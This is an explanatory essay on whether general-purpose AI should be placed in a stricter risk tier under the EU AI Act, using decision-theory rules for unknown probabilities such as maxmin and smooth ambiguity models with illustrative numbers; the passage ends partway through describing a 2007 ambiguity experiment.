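# Should general-purpose AI be placed in a higher risk tier because its uses are unknown?

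## Risk tiers, declared uses and unknown probabilities

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform many distinct tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and ranking job applicants, without being built for any one of them. Laws that regulate AI by risk sort systems into tiers, with heavier duties in the higher ones, usually according to what each system is for. General-purpose AI fits awkwardly into these laws. The purpose of a program sold for ranking job applicants is clear, but a general-purpose model has many possible uses, most of them harmless, and nobody knows in advance how often people will use it for the harmful ones.

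People disagree about how regulators should respond when they don't know a system's uses. Some think this ignorance is a reason for caution, so the stricter tier should apply by default unless someone shows that the system belongs in another. Others reply that not knowing the uses is no evidence that they are dangerous, and that strict duties are a burden even when the uses turn out benign. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several rules for choices with unknown probabilities. A regulator could plan for the worst plausible probability of harm, raise its risk estimate as the uncertainty grows, or check whether one choice is best on every plausible estimate. Still others would set the unknown probability aside and classify AI by its concrete use or measured capability.

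### Why the tier depends on intended purpose

Risk tiers are meant to keep regulation proportionate, with strict rules for a few dangerous applications and light rules or none for the rest. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main example. The Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Nobody can judge either without knowing the setting. For example, a program that scores writing does little harm if it misfiles customer emails, but a good deal if it mismarks school-leaving exams.

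The Act therefore relies on *intended purpose*, the use that the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The concept comes from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that it suited the AI lawmakers had in mind at the time, which was statistical software with a fixed job. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. It was mostly a regression on a handful of variables, and its purpose was clear.

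Declared purpose also has practical merits. The provider knows it before release, when most of the duties fall due, and an inspector can check it against documents. The drawback is that the provider writes those documents. The Act's broader concept of *reasonably foreseeable misuse* covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. But it mainly governs how the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, and has much less effect on which tier a system belongs in.

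Software without a fixed purpose was already on the market when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had come out in June 2020, and Boine and Rolnick point out that it had no intended purpose. In their account, European policymakers noticed the gap only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then added provisions on general-purpose AI to a text built around end uses, which Boine and Rolnick compare to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They were writing about a draft, and the final Act treats general-purpose models differently, but it still uses the concept they criticised. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the latest revision left the definition of intended purpose unchanged.

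### The EU AI Act as amended in 2026

That revision is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the Act's structure and changed several of its dates.

| Category | What puts AI there | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine listed practices, such as social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025; the ninth from 2 December 2026 |
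| High-risk, Annex III | A listed use, such as hiring, exam scoring or credit scoring | Strict duties before release | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | A safety role in a product that EU safety law already covers | Strict duties before release | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Certain functions, such as generating synthetic images or text | Duties to disclose or to mark output | 2 August 2026, with a short grace period for some older systems |
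| Minimal risk | Everything else | No duties particular to the tier | – |
| General-purpose models (separate track) | The generality and capability of the model | Duties on the model's provider | 2 August 2025 |

The high-risk category matters most here because it carries the expensive duties. Its providers must run a risk management process, meet quality criteria for their training data, draw up technical documentation, keep a quality management system, and put the product through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, a system can enter the category through product safety, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. A system on that list is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk to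 health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes that assessment itself, records it before release and registers the system.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed those for Annex III uses by sixteen months from the original date of 2 August 2026, mainly because the technical standards for compliance were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems. Europe's strict tier therefore has no track record from which to measure its costs or benefits.

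The transparency category carries lighter obligations. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The amendment gives a provider's declared purpose more weight in one provision and less in another. It narrows one route into the high-risk category. A component of a product now has a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a convenience feature does not qualify merely because it is part of a regulated machine. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts, whatever the provider intended. The new ninth prohibition, by contrast, covers AI that produces realistic intimate images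 of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. In the second case, declaring an innocent purpose is no defence. European lawmakers have thus shown that they will look beyond a system's declared use, though they did so for one harm that they could describe exactly.

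### Models and systems

The last row of the table is a separate track because the Act distinguishes a *model* from a *system*. A general-purpose AI model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of product. Under *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a passage of the Act's preamble, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines OpenAI's GPT models with a chat window.

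IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from an association of privacy professionals, explains that no single risk category would fit general-purpose AI because its risk depends on the context in which it is used. The legislators therefore wrote a separate chapter for these models, Chapter V, which classifies them by capability. All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under it. Providers have more duties if their models carry *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

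Under *Recital 100* in Mishcon de Reya's online edition, a system built on a general-purpose model is a *general-purpose AI system* if it can serve a variety of purposes. As IAPP points out, this is one kind of AI system, and Chapter V does not cover it. It is classified under the ordinary risk tiers according to its intended purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* names ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as products that the concept of intended purpose does not quite fit, since they have no specific purpose.

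A company that puts its own model into its own chatbot therefore has two sets of duties, one for the model and one for the system. The system becomes high-risk if its intended purpose includes a listed use. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 19 May 2026 as the date the Commission issued draft guidelines on this test. No article of the Act puts a system in the high-risk category merely because its uses are unknown. Whether a law ought to do so is a question about choice under uncertainty, where "risk" has a narrower meaning than in the Act.

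### Risk, ambiguity and unlisted uses

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable uncertainty, which he called risk, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Roulette is a case of risk because its outcomes and their probabilities are known. Many theorists doubted that the distinction affected behaviour. They argued that people who lack statistics still bet, and that the odds they accept reveal the probabilities they have in mind. If that were always so, every uncertainty would reduce to risk.

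*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, a 1961 paper by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, describes a gamble that counts against this. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. The player first chooses between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. Every winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Winning balls out of 90 |
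|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | anywhere from 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | anywhere from 30 to 90 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

Players very often take bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. Each choice looks sensible, since the player takes the bet whose odds are known. But if the player believes the urn holds *b* black balls, preferring red to black makes sense only if *b* is below 30. Bet III wins on the 30 red balls and the 60 − *b* yellow ones, or 90 − *b* in all. Preferring bet IV therefore makes sense only if 60 is more than 90 − *b*, which requires *b* to be above 30, so no single value of *b* can justify both choices.

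No single set of probabilities can produce both of the usual choices. The first choice requires P(red) > P(black). The second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which reduces to P(black) > P(red) and contradicts the first. Changing the size of the prize or assuming that the player dislikes gambling does not remove the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two possible outcomes, $100 or nothing.

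These choices also break the *sure-thing principle*, which the statistician L. J. Savage had made a foundation of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both bets of the first pair and $100 under both bets of the second, so it should not affect either choice. Yet many of Ellsberg's respondents, including Savage, kept their choices after considering the conflict. Others, including the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the principle, and they tended to treat black and yellow as equally likely when in doubt.

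Ellsberg acknowledged that he had collected these answers informally, not in a controlled experiment. At most, they show that thoughtful people treat unknown odds differently from known ones, not that they are right to do so, let alone that a public authority should do the same with other people's money and safety.

The players were responding to what Ellsberg called *ambiguity*, which depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the information about how likely things are. Ambiguity lies between risk and complete ignorance. The player at the urn, for example, knows that the chance of red is exactly one third and that the chance of black is somewhere between zero and two thirds. In decision theory, a *prior* is a probability assignment that someone holds before further evidence arrives, and a *set of priors* contains every assignment that the evidence leaves plausible. This set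 has one member under risk and many under ambiguity.

The urn example assumes that the list of colours is complete. Suppose the urn might also hold a green ball, and nobody had thought of green. No range of probabilities for black and yellow would cover that possibility, and the bets would have no payout for green. An *unlisted use* of AI is similarly one that nobody has thought of, so it is missing from the list of possibilities to which probabilities are assigned, and a regulator cannot include it in a calculation. A use that is merely missing from a statute is different, because the legislature can add it once it sees the harm. The "nudification" apps behind the ninth prohibition were absent from the original list of banned practices, and the European Union cited their spread since the Act's adoption as a reason for adding them. But the 2024 Act already defined deep fakes, so lawmakers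 had at least the general danger in view.

### A numerical example

An example with invented numbers makes the question about ambiguity exact. Suppose a regulator must place a new AI product in either a standard tier, which imposes ordinary duties, or a high tier, which imposes strict duties before release. The product's use will turn out to be either harmful or benign. The table gives the net value to society in each case, in arbitrary units.

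| | Harmful use | Benign use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tier | −300 | 100 |
| High tier | −40 | 60 |

Strict duties cut the loss from harmful use by 260, though they do not eliminate the harm. If the use is benign, they waste 40 through delay, paperwork and features that never reach users.

Let *p* be the probability of harmful use. The expected value of a tier is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

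- Standard tier: 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*
- High tier: 60(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 60 − 100*p*

The two tiers have equal expected value when 40 = 300*p*, which gives *p* = 2/15, or about 0.133. The standard tier has the higher expected value below this *switching point*, and the high tier does above it. The switching point is well under one half because the loss that strict duties prevent is six and a half times the benefit they waste.

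The first case is a narrow tool, such as a program that only sorts invoices, for which long experience with similar tools gives a *p* of 0.10. This is risk in the strict sense. The standard tier scores higher, 60 to 50.

Now suppose a general-purpose model has many possible uses, there is little experience with it, and the evidence is consistent with any *p* from 0.02 to 0.30. The regulator's experts again give 0.10 as their single best estimate.

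| Probability of harmful use | Standard tier | High tier | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92 | 58 | Standard, by 34 |
| 0.10 | 60 | 50 | Standard, by 10 |
| 2/15 | 46.7 | 46.7 | Neither |
| 0.30 | −20 | 30 | High, by 50 |

The range includes probabilities on both sides of the switching point, so the right tier depends on the true probability, which the regulator does not know. A regulator who uses expected value needs only the average probability. Both formulas are linear in *p*, so averaging their results over all the plausible probabilities gives the same answer as putting the average probability into each formula. As long as that average is 0.10, the standard tier is better by 10, however wide the range is.

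The result depends on the estimate of 0.10, which is below the middle of the range, 0.16. If a regulator thought every value between 0.02 and 0.30 equally likely, the average would be 0.16, and the high tier would win, 44 to 36, by ordinary arithmetic and with no special rule for ambiguity. An estimate of 0.10 implies that the evidence favours the lower part of the range. It is easy to defend the high tier on the ground that the uses are unknown when the real reason is a belief that harmful use is more likely than the experts say, which is a disagreement about the estimate.

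The figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured these payoffs, a real model has millions of harmful and benign uses at once, and a real regulator has more than two options. But in the example, the narrow tool and the general-purpose model have the same payoffs and the same best estimate of the probability of harmful use. They differ only in how far the true probability might be from that estimate. This isolates the point in dispute, which is whether the general-purpose model's wider range is enough on its own to justify putting it in the high tier.

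## The case for assuming the worst plausible uses

A regulator can account for the width of the range of plausible probabilities by judging each tier at the worst probability in that range. In the numerical example, the worst probability is 0.30, at which the standard tier has an expected value of −20 and the high tier 30. The regulator therefore puts the general-purpose model in the high tier, although the experts' best estimate favours the standard tier. The narrow tool has only one plausible probability, so it stays in the standard tier. The regulator treats the two products differently only because the general-purpose model's probability is uncertain, and does not have to believe that the experts have underestimated the danger.

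### Maxmin expected utility

Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, give the value of an option as:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here *f* is an option, *u* measures how good each outcome is, *C* is the set of priors, and E_P is the expected value if the prior *P* is correct. Someone who follows the rule finds each option's lowest expected value across the priors in *C*, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. This is pessimistic about probabilities, but it doesn't assume that the worst outcome will happen. In the example, the regulator acts as if harmful use had a 30% chance, not as if it were certain.

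Gilboa and Schmeidler start from another of Ellsberg's thought experiments, this time with two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds only black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people know too little about urn B to settle on one prior, so they consider several and judge each bet by its lowest expected value across those priors. Suppose someone thinks that urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls. At worst, a bet on either colour from urn B is worth $30 on average, while a bet on either colour from urn A is worth $50.

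The theorem shows that a person chooses as if by maxmin expected utility exactly when their preferences satisfy five conditions, called axioms. Three are common in theories of rational choice: the person can rank any two options and ranks them consistently, a small enough change in the odds does not reverse a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall. A sixth axiom requires only that the person prefers some option to another, and it ensures that just one set *C* fits their preferences.

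The remaining two axioms set the theory apart. *Uncertainty aversion* means that if someone is indifferent between two options, they like a mixture of the two at least as much as either one. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a player bets on black or on red from urn B. If the urn holds *b* black balls, the chance of winning is half of *b*/100 plus half of (100 − *b*)/100, which is one half for every *b*. The mixture is a hedge because one bet does well exactly where the other does badly. It is worth $50 under every prior, while each bet alone could be worth as little as $30.

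The standard independence axiom rules out a preference for hedging. It requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two a person prefers. Someone indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B would then have to be indifferent between either bet and the coin-flip mixture, and so between urn B and urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a weaker axiom, *certainty-independence*, which applies only when the third option pays the same whatever happens. Mixing in a fixed payment provides no hedge, so it gives no reason to change the ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a fixed payment more easily than one with another gamble.

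The worst-case rule therefore belongs to a coherent theory of choice, although theorists dispute whether uncertainty aversion is rational. Hedging does not arise in the tier example because both tiers do worse as the probability of harmful use rises. Each tier's value is lowest at the top of the range, so maxmin gives the same answer as an ordinary expected-value calculation with *p* set to 0.30.

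### When a worst-case rule is reasonable

Philosophers and lawyers more often discuss a blunter rule, *maximin*, which ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. In the tier example, these are −300 for the standard tier and −40 for the high tier, so maximin also favours the high tier. The two rules would give different results if the evidence limited the probability of harmful use to between 0.02% and 0.05%. Maximin would still favour the high tier, but maxmin expected utility would favour the standard tier, by 99.8 to 59.95.

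Few people defend maximin for every choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of an option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, therefore limited it to special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner adapted Rawls's conditions to environmental policy and added one about realism. Under his version, maximin is reasonable when:

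- nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are
- the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes
- the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates maximin with two gambles. One pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the other pays $50 or earns a slap on the wrist. A player who has no idea of the odds should take the second. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical of maximin but accepts much of this reasoning. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he concludes that the rule makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution does not bring extremely significant losses.

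General-purpose AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within 50 years, and sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. But that question covers the whole technology, and a regulator classifying one product has a narrower task and may be able to say a good deal about its common uses. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where no probability can be ruled out, from bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within known limits. The tier example involves bounded uncertainty, and Sunstein thinks the pure kind is rare in regulation.

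A well-known objection to maximin is that it makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes the person has probabilities to disregard, and under pure uncertainty there are none. He concedes that the objection has force when the uncertainty is bounded and every probability within the bounds is small. The objection applies less to maxmin expected utility, because a low upper limit on the probability of the worst outcome also limits how much that outcome counts in the decision.

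Whether the downside is catastrophic depends on the use. Boine and Rolnick list harms that general-purpose AI could cause, from libel and bad advice to malware and help with weapons of mass destruction. The weapons are plainly the kind of outcome Gardiner had in mind. A biased hiring tool can seriously harm the people it rejects, but society can usually detect the bias and compensate them. In one of Boine and Rolnick's most alarming cases, researchers used a drug-discovery model to find 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That model was specialised and had a clear, benign purpose, so the case shows the danger of a particular capability but provides little evidence about the risks of generality.

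The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the example, strict duties mean giving up 40 of the 100 units that benign use would bring, which is not a small loss. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Strict duties are not a ban, so the actual loss depends on how burdensome they are. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. On his reading, caution can be reasonable even when it means giving up large gains, but only if the outcome is that bad.

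Hopster reports that scholars of precaution agree a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precaution. Many misuses of AI easily pass this test. For example, people have already used AI to make fake pornography of real women. It is harder to judge whether the extreme cases are realistic.

Together, Gardiner's conditions fit a few extreme uses, such as weapons development, much better than they fit general-purpose products as a class. Sunstein similarly considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. A regulator could accept this view and still see no reason to put an ordinary office assistant in the high tier.

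### Giving some weight to the best case

Maxmin does not account for benefits that might be lost through caution. A milder rule, *α-maxmin*, takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best expected values, where α (alpha) is the weight on the worst. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) traces the idea of judging options by both extremes back at least to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) turns it into a rule for regulators, which he calls the *α-precautionary principle*. Officials would identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing the two.

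In the tier example, the standard tier's expected value is 92 at best and −20 at worst, while the high tier's is 58 at best and 30 at worst. The standard tier therefore scores 92 − 112α and the high tier 58 − 28α.

| Weight on the worst case (α) | Standard tier | High tier | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 58 | Standard, by 34 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 51 | Standard, by 13 |
| 0.405 | 46.7 | 46.7 | Neither |
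| 0.50 | 36 | 44 | High, by 8 |
| 1 | −20 | 30 | High, by 50 |

The rule selects the high tier once α exceeds about 0.405, so a regulator can give the best case more weight than the worst and still choose that tier. Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because choosing α in this example amounts to choosing a probability, 0.02 + 0.28α. An α of one half gives a probability of 0.16, the middle of the range, whereas the experts' estimate of 0.10 corresponds to an α of about 0.29. The rule uses only the two ends of the range and leaves out whatever the experts know about the values in between.

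Farber likes the rule partly because it is transparent. Officials have to state how pessimistic they are being, which a technical model might obscure. A central office could also publish benchmark values of α to keep agencies consistent. In one of his two examples, climate change, he takes the worst case to be a loss of $1,000 trillion and the best to be a gain of $1 trillion. Even with an α of only 0.01, doing nothing has an expected cost of about $9 trillion, so large investments in prevention are worthwhile.

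The principle gives a different result for nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small particles. Nanotechnology could bring extraordinary benefits as well as serious harm, and when Farber wrote, nobody could say how likely either was. He thought the principle would probably not justify holding back research and development. He recommended continued safety research and, until more was known, limits on uses that might expose the public to the particles, but on balance no more precaution than for new chemicals in general. General-purpose AI resembles nanotechnology more than climate change, because its potential benefits are also very large. By the same reasoning, regulators would restrict particular uses before putting the whole technology in a high tier.

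A regulator unwilling to choose a value for α could rank one option above another only if it has both the better best case and the better worst case. Bardier and colleagues study a rule of this kind. In the example, the standard tier has the better best case and the high tier has the better worst case, so the rule ranks neither above the other and the regulator has to decide on some other basis.

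Caution can also be reasonable when there is no ambiguity. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a reasonable person may give worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. She thinks someone choosing for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should be about as cautious as a reasonable person could be. One of her illustrations weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. If *p* is known to be 0.10, benign use then has a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.90, harmful use has the remaining 0.19, and the high tier scores higher, 41 to 24.

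In a later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this attitude is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than aversion to ambiguity. If she is right, the cautious regulator should also move the invoice-sorting tool into the high tier, because it has the same payoffs and the same *p*. Her argument therefore supports regulating all uses more strictly, but it gives no reason to treat unknown uses more strictly than known ones.

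### The advocates of a stricter default

The people who pressed for stricter duties on general-purpose AI during the drafting of the AI Act relied on other arguments. Boine and Rolnick describe how the drafts changed. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed that general-purpose systems should not, as such, trigger any of the Act's duties because they have no intended purpose. Six months later, a new draft applied most of the high-risk duties to any general-purpose system that might have a high-risk use, unless the provider explicitly excluded such uses in its instructions. This was close to a high-risk default with an opt-out. In November 2022 the Council retreated and left the details to later legislation, after an impact assessment.

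The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper from an organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, went further than the second draft. It proposed that the Act cover general-purpose systems by default. Providers would have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, check regularly for new risks, and undergo a conformity assessment involving an outside body before release.

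The institute gave several practical reasons. New uses for AI appear faster than the EU can pass laws. The developer is in the best position to foresee misuse, and the small companies that build on its system may be unable to make it compliant themselves. Checking the developer's system once would spare hundreds of these companies the work. A single flaw in a general-purpose system can also spread to every product built on it. The institute added that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs. But it did not propose a rule for making decisions when probabilities are unknown, or compare the worst cases of different policies.

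Its argument about shared flaws works with ordinary expected value. Suppose that a flaw reaching many products doubles the harm from harmful use in both tiers, to 600 under standard duties and 80 under strict ones. The switching point then falls from 0.133 to about 0.071. At the experts' estimate of 0.10, the high tier now has the higher expected value, 46 compared with 30, and this result doesn't depend on the width of the range. The argument shows that more may be at stake with general-purpose AI, which would justify strict duties even if regulators knew the probabilities exactly.

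Boine and Rolnick come closer to worst-case reasoning when they write that companies should release these systems only after proving them safe. Their main reason is that the systems are unpredictable, since nobody can try every input in every context and developers keep changing their systems after testing them. But they do not give a range of probabilities or a decision rule either, and their specific recommendations are modest. They want providers to disclose the quick fixes they apply when users get around a safeguard, along with a public database of incidents and a channel for whistleblowers.

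They also give a reason to doubt that the existing high-risk duties would work as a default. Those duties assume that the provider knows the product's purpose before designing it. For example, a provider must use data that suit the people on whom the system will be used and reach an accuracy that suits the task. Nobody can do this for every possible use at once. In the tier example, strict duties prevent 260 of the 300 units of harm, but that figure may be too high if the provider does not know what it is guarding against. At a probability of 0.30, maxmin favors the high tier only if strict duties prevent more than about 93 of the 300 units, or just under a third. If they prevented less, putting the product in the high tier would make the worst case worse.

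### Where the range comes from

Under maxmin, the choice of tier in the example depends entirely on the highest probability in the range. If the evidence ruled out every probability above 0.13, the standard tier would have the better worst case, 48 to 47. Raising the limit to 0.14 would favor the high tier, 46 to 44. A regulator using this rule therefore needs a good reason for its choice of limit.

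Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of priors from a person's preferences, and their axioms do not require the set to match the evidence. Two regulators could read the same reports, satisfy every axiom, and use different ranges of probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention another interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. A public authority needs something closer to this, because it has to justify its range to the companies it regulates and to the courts.

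If we admit every probability from 0 to 1 because nobody can disprove any of them, the worst case is certain harm, and maxmin becomes the same as plain maximin. The high tier then wins whenever strict duties reduce the harm at all, however much they waste when the use is benign. Giving some weight to the best case helps only a little, since in the example the high tier wins once α, the weight on the worst case, passes 0.133.

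The same reasoning would apply to any open-ended tool. Spreadsheets, web browsers and programming languages have endless uses, some of them criminal, and nobody could have proved before their release that harmful use would be rare. If every such tool were in the high tier, the tier would no longer separate dangerous products from the rest. According to Sunstein, a society that spends heavily to eliminate every potential catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for lesser hazards, even those with a 90% chance of happening. Critics add that strict rules can also lead to catastrophe in the worst case.

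Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic is meant to prevent this, but it brings probability back in because, as Sunstein observes, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged how likely it is. The philosopher David Resnik offers a partial answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a threat can be plausible without being probable if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. Farber lets officials decide which outcomes are plausible enough to consider.

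For general-purpose AI, such arguments could come from recorded misuse of similar models, tests of what a model can do, or disagreement among experts. A regulator might use them to explain why a range includes 0.30 but not 0.60, although maxmin also faces the difficulty of how to change the range as new evidence arrives. A regulator who can give this explanation has a serious case for the high tier, but that case depends on evidence that harmful use could be fairly common. The fact that the uses are unknown is just as compatible with an upper limit of 0.05, at which the standard tier does better than the high tier, by 80 to 55.

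## The case for a surcharge that grows with uncertainty

Maxmin gives full weight to a probability of 0.30 as soon as it enters the range, even if most experts think it far too high. A milder view is that caution should grow with ambiguity, so that the penalty is small for a product whose risk estimates nearly agree and larger as they diverge. The regulator would start from the ordinary expected value of each tier and subtract a penalty based on how much that value depends on which estimate is right. Insurers do something similar when they charge more to cover a risk they understand poorly.

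### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gave this idea an exact form. They set the value of an option at:

V(f) = ∫ φ(E_P[u(f)]) dμ(P)

The symbols *f*, *u* and E_P mean the same as in the maxmin formula. The new symbols are μ (mu), which weights each prior by its plausibility, and φ (phi), which converts expected values into scores. To value an option, a decision-maker calculates its expected value under each prior, converts each result into a score with φ, and averages the scores, weighted by μ.

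The shape of φ determines how much disagreement among the priors matters. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value at the average probability, which is 0.10 in the tier example. If φ flattens as it rises, a drop in expected value lowers φ more than an equal rise raises it. Among options with the same average value, someone with such a φ prefers the one whose value varies least from prior to prior.

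The smooth model separates beliefs from tastes. The weights in μ describe the evidence, φ describes the attitude to ambiguity, and *u* describes the attitude to ordinary risk. In their 2002 working paper of the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji criticise maxmin for mixing the evidence with the attitude to ambiguity. Under maxmin, a larger set of priors could mean either that someone knows less or that they are more cautious about what they know. With the smooth model, officials in a dispute can at least find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how careful to be.

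The formula follows from three assumptions. First, people maximize expected utility when they gamble at known odds. Second, they also do so when they bet on which prior is correct, for example on which of several experts is best informed. Third, they value an option as they would a bet of this second kind that yields, under each prior, what the option would be worth if that prior were true. People are then averse to ambiguity if they are more cautious about the second kind of bet than the first. For example, someone may believe there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is right, but trust that figure less than a 20% chance in a lottery.

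### The two tiers under the model

Suppose the regulator in the tier example has two reports, one putting the probability of harmful use at 0.02 and the other at 0.30. The regulator gives them weights of 5/7 and 2/7, which average to the experts' 0.10. Suppose also that φ(*x*) = −exp(−*ax*), where a larger *a* means more aversion to ambiguity. This form and the straight line are the only ones possible for an averse person whose attitude is constant, meaning that adding the same amount to every outcome never changes their ranking of the options.

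At *a* = 0.01, the standard tier's expected values of 92 and −20 have scores of about −0.399 and −1.221. Their weighted average is −0.634, the same score as a guaranteed value of 45.6. The standard tier is therefore worth 45.6 to this regulator, although its average expected value is 60. The same calculation gives 49.2 for the high tier, so the regulator prefers it.

| Aversion to ambiguity (*a*) | Standard tier | High tier | Better choice |
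|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | Standard |
| 0.005 | 53.1 | 49.6 | Standard |
| 0.0075 | 49.4 | 49.4 | Almost equal |
| 0.01 | 45.6 | 49.2 | High |
| 0.1 | −7.5 | 41.1 | High |
| 1 | −18.7 | 31.3 | High |
| Without limit | −20 | 30 | High |

The *ambiguity premium* is the expected value someone would give up to have the probability fixed at its average. At *a* = 0.01, it is 14.4 for the standard tier and only 0.8 for the high tier. The standard tier's expected value differs by 112 between the two reports and the high tier's by 28, so strict duties work like insurance against the pessimistic report being right. The high tier's ordinary expected value is 10 units lower, so it becomes the better choice once this insurance is worth more than 10 units.

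For small values of *a*, the premium grows roughly with the square of the disagreement. Suppose better evidence halves the gap, so that the two reports give 0.06 and 0.20 with the same weights. The average is still 0.10, but at *a* = 0.01 the standard tier's premium falls from 14.4 to 3.4, and the standard tier scores 56.6 against the high tier's 49.8. Maxmin would still favour the high tier, by 40 to 20. Under the graded rule, evidence that narrows the range can therefore count in favour of the standard tier without ruling out every probability above the switching point.

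The bottom row of the table is the maxmin result. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, in general, as aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the ranking of options approaches the maxmin ranking over the priors that have some weight. A regulator who finds maxmin too extreme can choose a smaller *a* and still be cautious about ambiguity.

### Measuring attitudes to ambiguity

Evidence about a product can help settle the weights, but not *a*, which has to come from somebody's attitude. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, measured such attitudes with four urns, each holding ten balls that could be red or black. Subjects chose a colour to bet on for each urn, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer for the bet, and the sale went ahead if the offer was above the named price. This gave subjects a reason to name what they thought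 the bet was worth.

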